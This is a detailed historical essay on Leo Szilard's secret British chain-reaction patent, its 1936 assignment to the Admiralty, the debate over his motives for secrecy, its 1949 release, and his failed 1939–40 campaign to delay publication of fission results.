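# Leo Szilard's secret chain-reaction patent and its assignment to the British Admiralty

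## The patent and how the Admiralty came to hold it, 1933–1936

Leo Szilard (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-born physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, about five years before anyone discovered that a uranium atom can split. In a chain reaction, one nuclear reaction releases particles that set off further reactions of the same kind. Nuclear power stations and atomic bombs depend on such chain reactions. Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea in 1934, and in 1936 he transferred the patent to the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, so that the Patent Office would not publish it. The patent stayed secret until September 1949.

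Szilard obtained two British patents with the same title, "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements". The secret patent, number 630,726, covers the chain reaction. The open patent, number 440,023, covers making radioactive elements with neutrons, and the Patent Office published it in the ordinary way. Neither has much to do with Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to persuade physicists outside Germany not to publish results on fission, though accounts of his life often conflate the two episodes. People who debate whether researchers should withhold ideas that could speed up dangerous AI now discuss the case too.

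### Neutrons, chains and critical size

An atom's nucleus is positively charged and repels other positive charges. Until the early 1930s this made it hard to turn one element into another, because the usual projectiles were also positively charged. A few got into a nucleus, but most lost their energy to electrons along the way. In 1932 James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which weighs about as much as a proton but has no charge. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, so a neutron can enter even the nucleus of a heavy element.

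Suppose a neutron enters a nucleus and the reaction releases another neutron, which enters a second nucleus. If every reaction releases one neutron, the chain runs at a constant, modest rate, and a single starting neutron will have caused 80 reactions after 80 steps. If every reaction releases two neutrons and both enter nuclei, the number of neutrons doubles at each step. After 80 doublings there are 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard's patent describes both kinds of chain, and he spent most of his effort on one that does not double.

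Size matters too. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of material, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. Below a certain size the losses win and the chain dies out; the smallest amount in which it keeps itself going is the critical size. An undated typescript in Szilard's papers, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, contains his attempt to calculate it. He wrote *s* for the density of neutrons at a distance *r* from the centre of a sphere, and set out this equation:

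D · d²(rs)/dr² + A · (rs) = 0, with D = aw/3 and A = w/(fa)

Here *a* is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, *w* is its average speed, and *f* is the average number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron. The D term describes neutrons spreading from crowded regions to emptier ones, and the A term describes the production of new ones. For a solid ball in empty space, the two balance at a critical radius of πa√(f/3). If it takes twelve collisions to produce a new neutron, the critical radius is about 6.3 times the average distance between collisions.

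Szilard considered a hollow shell around a neutron source. He expected that as the shell approached the critical thickness, it would give off a thousand or more times as many neutrons as a very weak source put in. He also saw that a jacket of water or lead would lower the critical thickness by scattering escaping neutrons back, and that a shell above that thickness could explode.

### Moonshine

Szilard had been a lecturer in Berlin, where he kept two packed suitcases in his room after Hitler took office. He left for Vienna in the spring of 1933 and went on to London, where he helped find posts for scholars whom German universities had dismissed. He had not yet worked in nuclear physics.

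On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *Nature* reported that he warned those who hoped to draw power from the transmutation of atoms that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled reading about the speech in the newspapers and thinking about it as he walked around London. He stopped for a red light at Southampton Row, and as he crossed the street, it occurred to him that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction if enough of it were in one place. He did not know which element that might be.

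The story comes from tapes that Szilard made more than 25 years later, and its date is uncertain. Richard Rhodes opens *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* with the scene and dates it to 12 September, the day after the speech, but Szilard said October on another occasion. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who discusses the patent at length on his blog Restricted Data, notes the dispute over timing but accepts that Szilard had the idea more than five years before the discovery of fission.

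Szilard's idea became a research programme early in 1934, after news that Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie had made ordinary elements radioactive by bombarding them. He now saw tools he could use to look for his element. He tried the idea on the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, but neither was enthusiastic.

### Beryllium, carbon and the double neutron

Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, a light metal. A beryllium nucleus appeared, from the masses published at the time, to weigh more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron into which it could break. Such a nucleus should break apart and release energy. Beryllium does not, so Szilard supposed that something held it together and that a neutron striking it might break it apart. He told Blackett that they ought to obtain a large mass of beryllium, which was then almost unobtainable. Blackett replied that he would have no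 luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia.

Szilard later explained that the arithmetic was wrong because it relied on an incorrect published mass for helium, an error that the physicist Hans Bethe uncovered. With modern masses, beryllium is lighter than its pieces by the equivalent of about 1.6 MeV (million electronvolts, the usual unit for the energy of a single nuclear reaction). The pieces include two helium nuclei, so any error in the mass of helium counts twice. An underestimate of about one part in 5,000 is enough to make stable beryllium look unstable.

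In the secret patent, Szilard referred to "efficient particles" rather than only to neutrons. He meant any particle with no positive charge and a mass close to the proton's or to a multiple of it. His worked example was a "doublet chain" that alternates between an ordinary neutron and a double neutron with twice the mass. A carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron and emits a single one. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs the single neutron and emits a double one, which restarts the cycle.

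| Step | Energy released |
|---|---|
| Carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron | +4.95 MeV |
| Beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron | −1.67 MeV |
| One full cycle | +3.3 MeV |
| Fission of one uranium nucleus, for comparison | about +200 MeV |

The figures for the separate steps are based on the assumption that a double neutron weighs the same as two single ones. The total does not depend on that assumption, because each cycle uses up one double neutron and makes another. A cycle yields about a sixtieth of the energy of a fission, though Wellerstein, on Restricted Data, puts it at about a hundredth. He also notes that 3.3 MeV is some 330,000 times what a molecule of TNT releases. But the chain is linear and does not grow, because each cycle leads to only one more.

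Szilard did include a reaction that would grow, in which a neutron strikes beryllium and two separate neutrons come out. Each such reaction uses up 1.67 MeV of the neutrons' energy, so a neutron that starts with 10 MeV could supply enough for five at most, even if it lost energy in no other way. In the typescript he also tried to make the doublet chain grow by adding a "multiplicator" element that would break double neutrons into pairs of single ones.

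No stable double neutron exists. The final specification of 1935 relied on such particles even more than the earlier drafts had. Szilard wrote that he had reason to believe in heavier isotopes of the neutron, added one made of four neutrons, and called it "essential" that two isotopes take part. When British officials reread the document in 1949, Perrin (1949), of the Ministry of Supply's atomic energy division, told Szilard that it seemed to rest on isotopes for which there was still no evidence. One reader of Wellerstein's blog has objected that Rutherford proposed multiple neutrons in 1920, in the same talk in which he proposed the neutron itself, so the notion was hardly eccentric. Wellerstein answered that speculating about such particles differs from seeking a patent monopoly on processes that need them. That seems right, but the objection does show that Szilard's mistake was a common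 sort for 1934.

Szilard came much closer to what physicists later found in a passage of his first application, of March 1934. He described "pure neutron chains", with ordinary neutrons as the only links. They would need what he called a metastable element, one heavy enough for its nucleus to break into parts and release energy, and he named uranium and thorium as examples. He removed the passage from the final specification. Wellerstein advises against reading it as a forecast of fission. Szilard's evidence that the two elements were metastable was that they emit alpha particles, but this is ordinary radioactive decay and does not show that an element can fuel a chain reaction. He also did not expect them to split. His addition of July 1934 mentions uranium only as a target that might give off X-rays when fast electrons hit it.

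The rest of the specification covers the engineering. An electrical discharge tube would supply the first neutrons, a liquid would carry heat away from the reacting material, and the heat would drive a turbine. Szilard could not identify a suitable material. He thought of testing all 92 elements one after another, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for the tests. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

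### One set of applications, two patents

Szilard filed his first application on 12 March 1934, about a month after the Joliot-Curies described their work in *Nature*. His American patent, *Process of Producing Radio-Active Elements* (Szilard, 1939), gives the same British filing date. He filed more applications as his ideas changed. The papers of W. J. Bowstead (1935), a London patent draughtsman who prepared the drawings and typing, list one from May 1934, one from 28 June, one from 4 July and two from September. These were provisional specifications, which secure an early date and leave the details for later. Szilard filed the complete specification on 9 April 1935.

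It did not have an easy passage. Bowstead's papers include a list of the examiner's queries on the 1934 applications. The examiner did not understand the word "neutrino", had never heard of a substance that Szilard called "triplogen", and wanted an explanation of the abbreviation for a million electronvolts. He also had a sharper question, about critical size. Szilard had put the density of neutrons at the bare surface of a critical sphere at zero. How, then, could a very large number of them come out of it? (In an equation like Szilard's, the outflow depends on how steeply the density falls towards the surface, so the two statements can both hold.)

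Szilard then divided the application. According to a letter from the patent agents A.A. Thornton & Co. (1949), the secret patent derives from the applications of 28 June and 4 July 1934. The material on making radioactive elements became the open patent, which the Patent Office issued on 12 December 1935. In it, Szilard proposed bombarding a thick layer of a suitable element with neutrons. Where he did not know which elements were suitable, he proposed bombarding a mixture of nearly all of them to see what became radioactive.

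### The law on secret patents

A patent normally gives an inventor a monopoly for some years in exchange for publishing the invention. Szilard did not want his invention published, because he thought a working chain reaction could cause violent explosions. The only way to get a patent without publication was through section 30 of the *Patents and Designs Act 1907*.

The section applied to "any improvement in instruments or munitions of war". As Parliament passed it, the inventor could assign such an invention to the Secretary of State for War or the Admiralty. Assignment legally transfers a patent to a new owner, and here it covered "all the benefit of the invention", with or without payment. Any promise of secrecy the inventor made in the deed was binding even if he had received nothing for it. These terms were harsher than those for ordinary government use of a patent. According to a parliamentary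 answer in Hansard (1912), ordinary use left the patent with the inventor, and the department agreed terms with him or had the Treasury settle them.

An assigned patent became secret only if the government department that now owned it certified to the comptroller, the head of the Patent Office, that secrecy was in the public interest. The department had to do this before the complete specification was published. The comptroller then kept the papers in a sealed packet for the life of the patent, and only the department or a law officer of the Crown could order him to open it. Nobody could petition to have the patent revoked. The department could lift the secrecy whenever it chose.

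An inventor could therefore ask for secrecy, but only a government department could order it. Wellerstein writes that the Patent Office withheld the specification at Szilard's request, while Perrin told Szilard in 1949 that the restrictions came at the Admiralty's request. Both descriptions are fair. Szilard wanted secrecy, but to get it he had to find officials willing to treat a speculative scheme for nuclear energy as a matter of armaments. He could at least show them the scheme without risking the patent, because under the Act disclosure to the War Office or the Admiralty did not count as publication.

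### Woolwich and the Admiralty

Szilard tried the army first. The War Office had already turned him down once when Claremont Haynes & Co., the firm acting for him, wrote on 16 September 1935 to suggest a meeting. On 27 September Szilard went to the Research Department at Woolwich, in south-east London, and explained his ideas to the Director of Radiological Research. On 8 October Coombes (1935), writing from the office of the Director of Artillery, thanked Szilard for his trouble and confirmed the earlier decision that, for its own purposes, the army saw "no reason to keep the specification secret". The letter gives no technical reasons, so it is impossible to tell from it whether Woolwich found an error in the physics or simply saw no weapon there.

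The navy was Szilard's remaining option. His standing had improved by this time. In the summer of 1934 he had borrowed the radium at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London and shown, with the young physicist T. A. Chalmers, that its gamma rays knock neutrons out of beryllium. The work led to a fellowship at Oxford, where his employer from 1935 was Frederick Lindemann, head of the Clarendon Laboratory and later Winston Churchill's science adviser. Lindemann knew of the chain-reaction idea long before the discovery of fission, according to the introduction to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, an online edition of wartime letters.

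The Admiralty accepted the patent early in 1936. Sources differ on the month, probably because they are dating different steps. The reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the Admiralty's acceptance to February, while Wellerstein dates the Patent Office's acceptance of the specification as valid to late March. The Admiralty had to act first, because an accepted specification would ordinarily have been made public. If the February date is right, Szilard secured secrecy only weeks before that would have happened.

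Szilard took no money for the patent. He had offered the government the open patent on the same terms, and it had declined. It is less clear why the Admiralty wanted what the War Office had refused. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian says that secret patents were unusual at the time and suggests that the authorities were humouring Szilard, "perhaps a demonstration of their patience". Accepting the patent placed little burden on the navy, since there was nothing to pay and the Act put the comptroller in charge of the sealed packet.

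## Why Szilard wanted the patent kept secret

Szilard said long afterwards that he had wanted to keep a dangerous idea from the public. He had given a similar reason, more briefly, in a letter of May 1936. Wellerstein thinks he was trying to make the British government take the idea seriously. Szilard's letters from 1936 also suggest that he wanted scientists to decide how industry used nuclear physics. These explanations concern the patents of 1934–36, not the secrecy campaign of 1939–40, which followed the discovery of fission and had a clearer motive.

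### Keeping the idea from the public

Szilard traced his alarm to *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913, which he read in 1932 while still in Berlin. In the novel, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry comes to run on atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in 1956. Szilard recalled that the book impressed him but that he took it for fiction. Once he had worked out the laws of a chain reaction, he knew from Wells what it would mean, and "I did not want this patent to become public". He could keep it secret only by assigning it to the government.

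Szilard gave a plainer explanation in a letter of 15 January 1957 to Samuel Glasstone, who wrote reference books on atomic energy. He said he had wanted secrecy because he was convinced that a working chain reaction could be "used to set up violent explosions". Both statements are recollections, as he wrote to Glasstone 21 years after the assignment and made the tapes later still.

Some evidence from the time supports Szilard. By May 1934, two months after his first application, he was working out whether a reaction in heavy hydrogen could cause an explosion. He concluded that the Cavendish Laboratory, Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, could not cause one in any straightforward way with its equipment. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) quotes Szilard's warning to the British government about "explosive bodies" that would be "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary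 bombs".

That warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the law allowed secrecy only for munitions and Szilard had to present his invention as one whatever his reason for wanting secrecy. His private letters are stronger evidence, because the physicists he wrote to had no power to make a patent secret. In a letter to the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft dated 21 May 1936, Szilard (1936) discussed the multiple neutrons on which the secret patent relied. He wrote that nobody knew whether they existed, that references to them in patents were therefore "either misleading or dangerous", and that he had taken care to keep such patents out of print.

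Szilard also held back from giving talks. In January 1936 Cockcroft had invited him to speak on slow neutrons at the Kapitza Club, a discussion group for Cambridge physicists. In May Szilard apologised for still being unable to talk about them "or any other similar subject in public", but he wanted to discuss some unpublished observations in private with Cockcroft and two of his colleagues.

### Getting the government to look

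Szilard could have kept his idea secret without applying for a patent. Wellerstein, in his interview with Grace, says Szilard applied because he wanted to interest the governments he trusted, and that he never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Security officials and technical experts would have to examine a secret military patent closely, and by Wellerstein's account Szilard hoped they would take enough interest to pay for an investigation.

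Szilard had an idea that other physicists found unexciting, and no money to test it. Approaching the War Office at least got him a hearing from its technical staff at Woolwich.

But this account rests mostly on inference. Wellerstein says only that this is what Szilard "appears" to have been doing, and he cites no request to the War Office or the Admiralty for research money. When the War Office turned Szilard down in October 1935, it was answering a question about secrecy. When Szilard explained to Cockcroft why he had approached a government department, he did not mention experiments. He had also offered the government the open patent, on making radioactive elements, which would have been an odd choice if he wanted to interest the armed forces.

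### Scientists as trustees

Szilard gave his fullest explanation of why he patented nuclear physics in his 1936 letters. In a letter of 21 May, evidently to Rutherford, he wrote that he could not regard such patents as his property "in any sense whatever" and had taken them out as "a sort of self-appointed trustee". He thought the people who should decide what to do with them were Rutherford, Chadwick, Cockcroft, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who in 1934 had made elements radioactive with neutrons. Szilard told Cockcroft that physicists should not profit from such patents, and that he would rather withdraw his own if nobody could find a disinterested way to control them.

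Szilard thought the value of the patents depended on whether heavy neutrons existed. If they did, enormously efficient neutron sources might be possible, and an industrial revolution could follow. Scientists could then use the patents to gain "some measure of influence" over a "dangerous development". If they did not, nuclear physics would have very limited industrial uses, and physicists need not bother with patents, except perhaps to raise research money for universities poorer than Oxford and Cambridge.

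In March 1934 Szilard had imagined simply assigning the patents to the Cavendish, a university laboratory that could not have kept them secret. He gave up the plan after Fermi's discoveries that spring and some conversations with Mark Oliphant, a physicist at the Cavendish, and then tried to assign all the patents to a government department. So he probably did not settle on secrecy until after his first application. This is awkward to square with his later reminiscences, in which he goes straight from the application to the Admiralty.

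Szilard's file contains letters to Cockcroft dated 1 April, 21 May and 27 May 1936, none of them marked as a draft. The letter of 27 May reworks the one from six days earlier. Szilard opens with the same apology about the Kapitza Club and explains the patents again from the beginning, without mentioning that he had written before. Cockcroft therefore probably received only the last version. Szilard did send a letter to Rutherford, since he told Cockcroft so on 27 May and enclosed a copy.

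When Szilard revised his letter to Cockcroft, he changed "socially dangerous development" to "politically dangerous development" and removed the passage about keeping misleading or dangerous patents unpublished. He also removed an admission about his unpublished observations, which he thought might be evidence of a particle made of four neutrons. He had written that one implication of such a particle was "rather frightening" and that he had felt it might be better not to publish, though he was probably taking "a rather exaggerated view of these things". Cockcroft may never have read this admission, but Rutherford may have, since the letter to him mentions an enclosed copy of the one to Cockcroft.

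Szilard had reason to stress that he was not seeking personal gain because, as Weart explains, leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money from his patents, which offended their idea of how a scientist should behave. He offered both patents to the government for nothing, which supports his claim.

A bigger problem for this account is that it does not explain why Szilard assigned the secret patent to the Admiralty. The assignment gave the navy all the benefit of the patent and left scientists with no say over it. When Szilard asked in May 1936 what to do with his patents, he was writing mainly about the open one, which the government had declined and he still held. His wish for trustees explains why he filed applications on nuclear physics, but he gave up any chance of having trustees control the chain reaction when he assigned that patent to the navy. His fear of explosions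 explains the assignment much better.

Szilard also had another scheme for control by scientists, one without patents. In 1935, according to Weart, he told one professor that his ideas might bring a disaster before they brought an industrial revolution, and that scientists in the field would need something like a "conspiracy". He also wrote to Lindemann, his employer at Oxford, proposing that physicists share results in the "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected little support, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

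In July 1945 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, answered a letter from General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project, who was looking for evidence against Szilard. In his reply, which appears in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he recalled that in Oxford before the war Szilard had "advocated some agreement between scientists" not to help apply chain reactions to lethal purposes. He added that he had not taken Szilard's conversation very seriously.

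Cherwell was writing at least seven years after the event, and the agreement he described differs from the one proposed in 1935. An agreement to share results only among trusted colleagues would not stop those colleagues from building a weapon. Szilard may have suggested both agreements, or Cherwell may have misremembered the one he had in writing.

### Whom he told

Szilard wanted to contain his ideas, but he talked about them a good deal. Some of the evidence is in his 1934 correspondence with the General Electric Company, a British electrical manufacturer, while other conversations are known only from his recollections.

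| Person | When | What Szilard told them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, physicists | Apparently early 1934 | The chain reaction; to Blackett, also beryllium as a candidate | Recollection |
| Hugo Hirst, head of General Electric | 17 March 1934 | That physicists might be wrong to rule out industrial atomic energy | Letter written at the time |
| A. H. Railing, General Electric head office | By early April 1934 | Practical uses of nuclear physics, not specified | Letters written at the time |
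| Mark Oliphant, physicist | Spring 1934 | The patents, and why they might be useful | Letters written two years later |
| C. C. Paterson, General Electric laboratories | July 1934 | Artificial substitutes for radium in medicine | Letters written at the time |
| Chaim Weizmann, chemist | Undated | The chain reaction, and the need for £2,000 | Recollection |

Szilard wrote the letter to Hirst, the earliest of these documents, five days after his first patent application. He sent Hirst, who was on holiday in Cannes, a copy of *The World Set Free*. He recommended the first three paragraphs of a chapter on the new source of energy and called the other parts of the book, which include the atomic war, "rather boring". "Of course, all this is moonshine", he wrote, using Rutherford's word, but he added that the novelists might prove better than the scientists at forecasting industrial applications.

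So Wells was on Szilard's mind that month, as Szilard later said, but in this letter he was interested in Wells's forecast of industrial power. According to a review of William Lanouette's biography in The New York Review of Books, Szilard at first thought only of generating power and realised the military implications later. The letter fits that account but is weak evidence for it, because Szilard was trying to interest an electrical company and had little reason to discuss the destruction of cities. If there was a delay, it was short, since by May he was calculating the chances of an explosion.

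Szilard was more guarded with Paterson. He left a specification at the laboratories, and in July Paterson replied that it contained nothing really new and would have no practical value. In August Paterson added that producing even a tiny current of alpha particles would take several thousand kilowatts. Szilard replied that the company had underestimated the efficiency of his method by a factor of at least ten million and had credited the Joliot-Curies with Fermi's discovery. In October the company admitted the misattribution but did not change its decision.

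None of Paterson's letters mentions a chain reaction. Szilard explained that he had kept to one subject because he wanted to claim only what he could support from published experiments. He had discussed applications going "much beyond" it with Railing, but the General Electric Company correspondence does not record what they were, so it is unclear whether he offered the chain reaction to a commercial firm. The letters do show that Szilard had an ordinary reason to apply for patents, since Paterson wanted him to patent any further ideas before submitting them.

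If Szilard's memory is right, Weizmann heard about the chain reaction, understood the idea, and asked the chemist Michael Polanyi whether to find the money for the experiment. Polanyi thought that somebody ought to do it. Szilard did not learn until late 1945 that Weizmann had tried and failed to raise the money.

In these conversations Szilard was looking for someone to pay for his own work on a chain reaction, so he cannot have wanted to prevent all work on it. The conversations fit better with a wish to keep the idea out of print while discussing it with selected people, which is close to what he proposed to Lindemann. The approach to General Electric fits less well, but it came in 1934, before any known attempt to get the patent made secret. He may have become more cautious over the next year.

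### Fear of Germany

Popular accounts often give a simpler motive. According to the Space.com article *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, Szilard assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep Germany from developing an atomic bomb first.

This belief is understandable, because Szilard had fled Hitler and in Wells's novel the atomic war is fought against Germany and Austria. Szilard also expected a real war. He recalled that when Oxford offered him a fellowship, he told Polanyi he would stay in England until one year before the war and then move to New York. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard was less worried about Germany in 1933–34 than in 1939, but this may somewhat underrate how early Szilard saw war coming.

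Although Szilard expected a war with Germany, there is very little evidence that he expected a German bomb before 1939. He did not mention Germany in his 1936 letters to Cockcroft and Rutherford, or in his explanation to Glasstone. In his reminiscences, he first speaks of keeping something secret from the Germans when he comes to the discovery of fission. The closest thing to earlier evidence is his 1935 proposal to Lindemann to restrict results to a few countries. He named England and America, so Germany was presumably not on the list. Yet a year later he proposed Fermi, who worked in Rome under Mussolini, as one of the people to decide the future of his patents.

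His behaviour in 1938 does not suggest a fear of a German bomb either. The Munich crisis that September convinced him that war was coming, but on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent because he could not make the process work. He reversed the decision in January 1939, after learning of fission. His interest in the patent seems to have depended on whether he thought a chain reaction was possible, even as war with Germany came closer.

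### What remains uncertain

Szilard may have both wanted scientists to control the industrial uses of nuclear physics and feared that publishing the chain reaction would help someone make a bomb. The letters of 1936 support both motives. He may also have hoped that the government would pay for experiments, but that motive is the hardest to document.

Szilard's full correspondence with the War Office and the Admiralty would be the best test of Wellerstein's account. A request for experiments would strongly support it, while a request for secrecy alone would favour Szilard's explanation. A record of what he told Railing would show whether he was willing to entrust the chain reaction to a company in spring 1934. A letter from before 1939 that gave Germany as the reason for secrecy would make the popular version plausible again. The British government has searched for the official file on the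 patent but could not find it.

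## What the secrecy changed

Keeping the patent secret could have mattered only if someone reading it in 1936 would have learned something dangerous. Wellerstein and Gene Dannen, a long-time researcher of Szilard's life, argued about this in the comments under one of Wellerstein's essays. They disagree more about how fully the patent describes a bomb than about what Szilard feared.

### Whether the patent held a dangerous secret

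Wellerstein thinks the patent does not describe a bomb and barely describes a reactor. In his reading, the apparatus would take in electrical energy and at best give back somewhat more, because the main chain does not grow and would probably lose neutrons along the way. He thinks people at the time were right to see no military importance in the patent.

Dannen replies that Szilard had the principle of a bomb. He points to the passage on critical thickness, where Szilard wrote that above the critical value "I can produce an explosion". Szilard's typescript *Transmutation of chemical elements* has nearly the same sentence. Dannen also credits Szilard with naming beryllium, bromine and, correctly, uranium as likely fuels. In his view, other physicists did not believe that atomic energy was possible, and were not rejecting the details of the scheme, since they had not read the applications.

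Wellerstein answered that Dannen was picking the correct pieces out of many errors. To know that his scheme could make a bomb, Szilard would have needed to know that the reactions happened, released energy, and ran fast enough to release a lot of it before the material blew apart. Wellerstein especially doubts the speed, because Szilard was relying largely on delayed radioactive decay. He accepts that Szilard may have believed a bomb was possible, but not that he had strong reasons to.

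The sentence about an explosion is correct, but it depends on a material that Szilard did not have. He had not measured how readily any element makes new neutrons, and a substance in which neutrons never multiply has no critical thickness. A reader in 1936 would have learned what a suitable element could do, but not which element was suitable. Thomson and Blackett had heard the idea from Szilard and had not pursued it, so most readers would probably have passed over it too. But a published patent would have reached more people, and publication could have mattered if even one of them had taken the idea seriously.

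Fermi and the Berlin group of Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner bombarded uranium with neutrons in the 1930s and thought they were making heavier elements. Dannen believes Szilard would have discovered that uranium emits neutrons if he had tried it, because he was looking for them. If that is right, Szilard's hint about uranium was the most dangerous thing he wrote.

But the hint is in his application of March 1934, not in the secret patent as the Patent Office finally printed it. Wellerstein thinks Szilard took it out. Dannen says that chains of ordinary neutrons were still in the specification of April 1935, and suspects that an examiner disallowed them. Either way, publication in 1936 would probably not have revealed the hint. In the open patent, Szilard included uranium and thorium in the mixture of elements he proposed to bombard, but he did not suggest that a chain reaction might follow.

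### What the Admiralty and Szilard did with the patent

There is no sign that the Admiralty did anything with the idea. Wellerstein told Grace that the authorities were not interested in paying for an investigation. The events of 1939 fit this. Weart traces official British work on uranium to G. P. Thomson, who decided to warn the government after reading French results published that April. Szilard had described a chain reaction to Thomson, among other physicists, five years earlier. If the navy had been studying the patent, its own experts would probably have raised the alarm in January, when news of fission spread. The official file is missing, however, and could contain evidence that the Admiralty did act.

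By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up as well. His last candidate was the metal indium, which seemed to form more radioactive varieties than it should. After two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, he found an explanation that did not require neutrons to split the indium. Because of that failure, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December asking it to withdraw the patent.

A few weeks later, in Princeton, the physicist Eugene Wigner told Szilard about fission. Szilard saw that the two fragments of a uranium nucleus would be too heavy for their charge and should emit neutrons. He cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939 and confirmed this by letter on 2 February.

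### The independent discoveries of 1939

Fission supplied the part that Szilard's scheme had lacked, and other physicists quickly saw that it might make a chain reaction possible. While Szilard was in bed with a fever, Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University, had the same idea and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie began experiments on fission in late January with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski.

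On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn, working as guests at Columbia, found that uranium gives off about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Fermi's group also found the neutrons, and the Paris group reported them in *Nature* in mid-March. In a 1963 statement included in *America 1938 through November 1940*, a file of his drafts and recollections, Szilard said that the other two groups reached the same conclusion independently at about the same time. Without needing to read his patent, they had cut his lead from more than five years to days or weeks.

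In the interview with Grace, Wellerstein argues that the patent's main use was to keep Szilard interested in the subject, so that he was ready when fission was discovered. The experiment of 3 March supports this view. Szilard already owned a block of beryllium that he had ordered for such experiments, and he had it sent from England. Radium inside the block made the beryllium release slow neutrons, an effect he had used in 1934. Because the neutrons used to split the uranium were slow, any fast ones had to come from fission. With the equipment Zinn had built, the test took one afternoon. Fermi's first attempt went less well because his source gave off fast neutrons, and he eventually borrowed Szilard's.

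Years of thought and experiment prepared Szilard, and he could have done that work without secrecy or even a patent. The work did not put him far ahead of Fermi and Joliot-Curie, but it meant that one of the first people to detect the neutrons from fission had been worrying about explosions since 1934.

### The release of 1949

The secret patent came up again in March 1949, when Szilard wrote to George Meier, who handled his British patents in London. The enquiry reached Perrin at the Ministry of Supply. In June he replied that his division saw no reason to keep the restrictions but would first ask the American Atomic Energy Commission, as Szilard had suggested. In July he added that the patent "would be invalid in law" and was therefore of no interest to the British government. He could not easily give detailed reasons because the specification was still secret.

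By 5 August the Americans had raised no objection, and Perrin's division had told the Admiralty that it could release the patent. The official publication date is late September, days after President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test. The release was already under way by June, so it cannot have been a response to the test. Few people can have read the patent that autumn. On 3 November the patent agents A.A. Thornton & Co. told Meier that the Patent Office had just announced the patent's return to Szilard and that printed copies would be ready in about six weeks.

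The officials judged the patent after physicists had built working reactors and bombs. Their letters show that it was harmless and legally worthless by 1949, but they are weaker evidence that this was true in 1936. Still, their main criticism, that Szilard relied on particles for which there was no evidence, would have applied just as well in 1936.

### The secrecy campaign of 1939–40

After learning of fission, Szilard wanted to hide a much more specific fact, whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. He asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi to keep the matter secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In Szilard's account, he and Fermi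 both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later, Weart relates, Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on fission but nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published.

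The Columbia physicists had sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view until he heard of the French note and decided there was no secret left. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends.

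On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist working with Szilard, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Blackett and Cockcroft promised support from Britain. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it. A group in Washington that had been studying neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold future papers.

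The French refused to withhold their results. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, attributes this to a single letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent before all the Americans had agreed to secrecy. Weart, who used French papers and testimony, gives a fuller explanation. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. His group feared that if others published first, they would lose credit and, with it, money for research on nuclear power. They doubted that manuscripts circulating among four countries could be kept from the Germans. A news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French group's discovery.

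Within days George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, decided to publish everything. Szilard later said that Pegram had acted partly on a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Goldhaber had promised Szilard to keep them secret.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the modern figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this paper led to Thomson's warning and to two separate approaches by German scientists to their government. Szilard's campaign had failed to stop a paper whose suppression might have delayed official interest in Germany.

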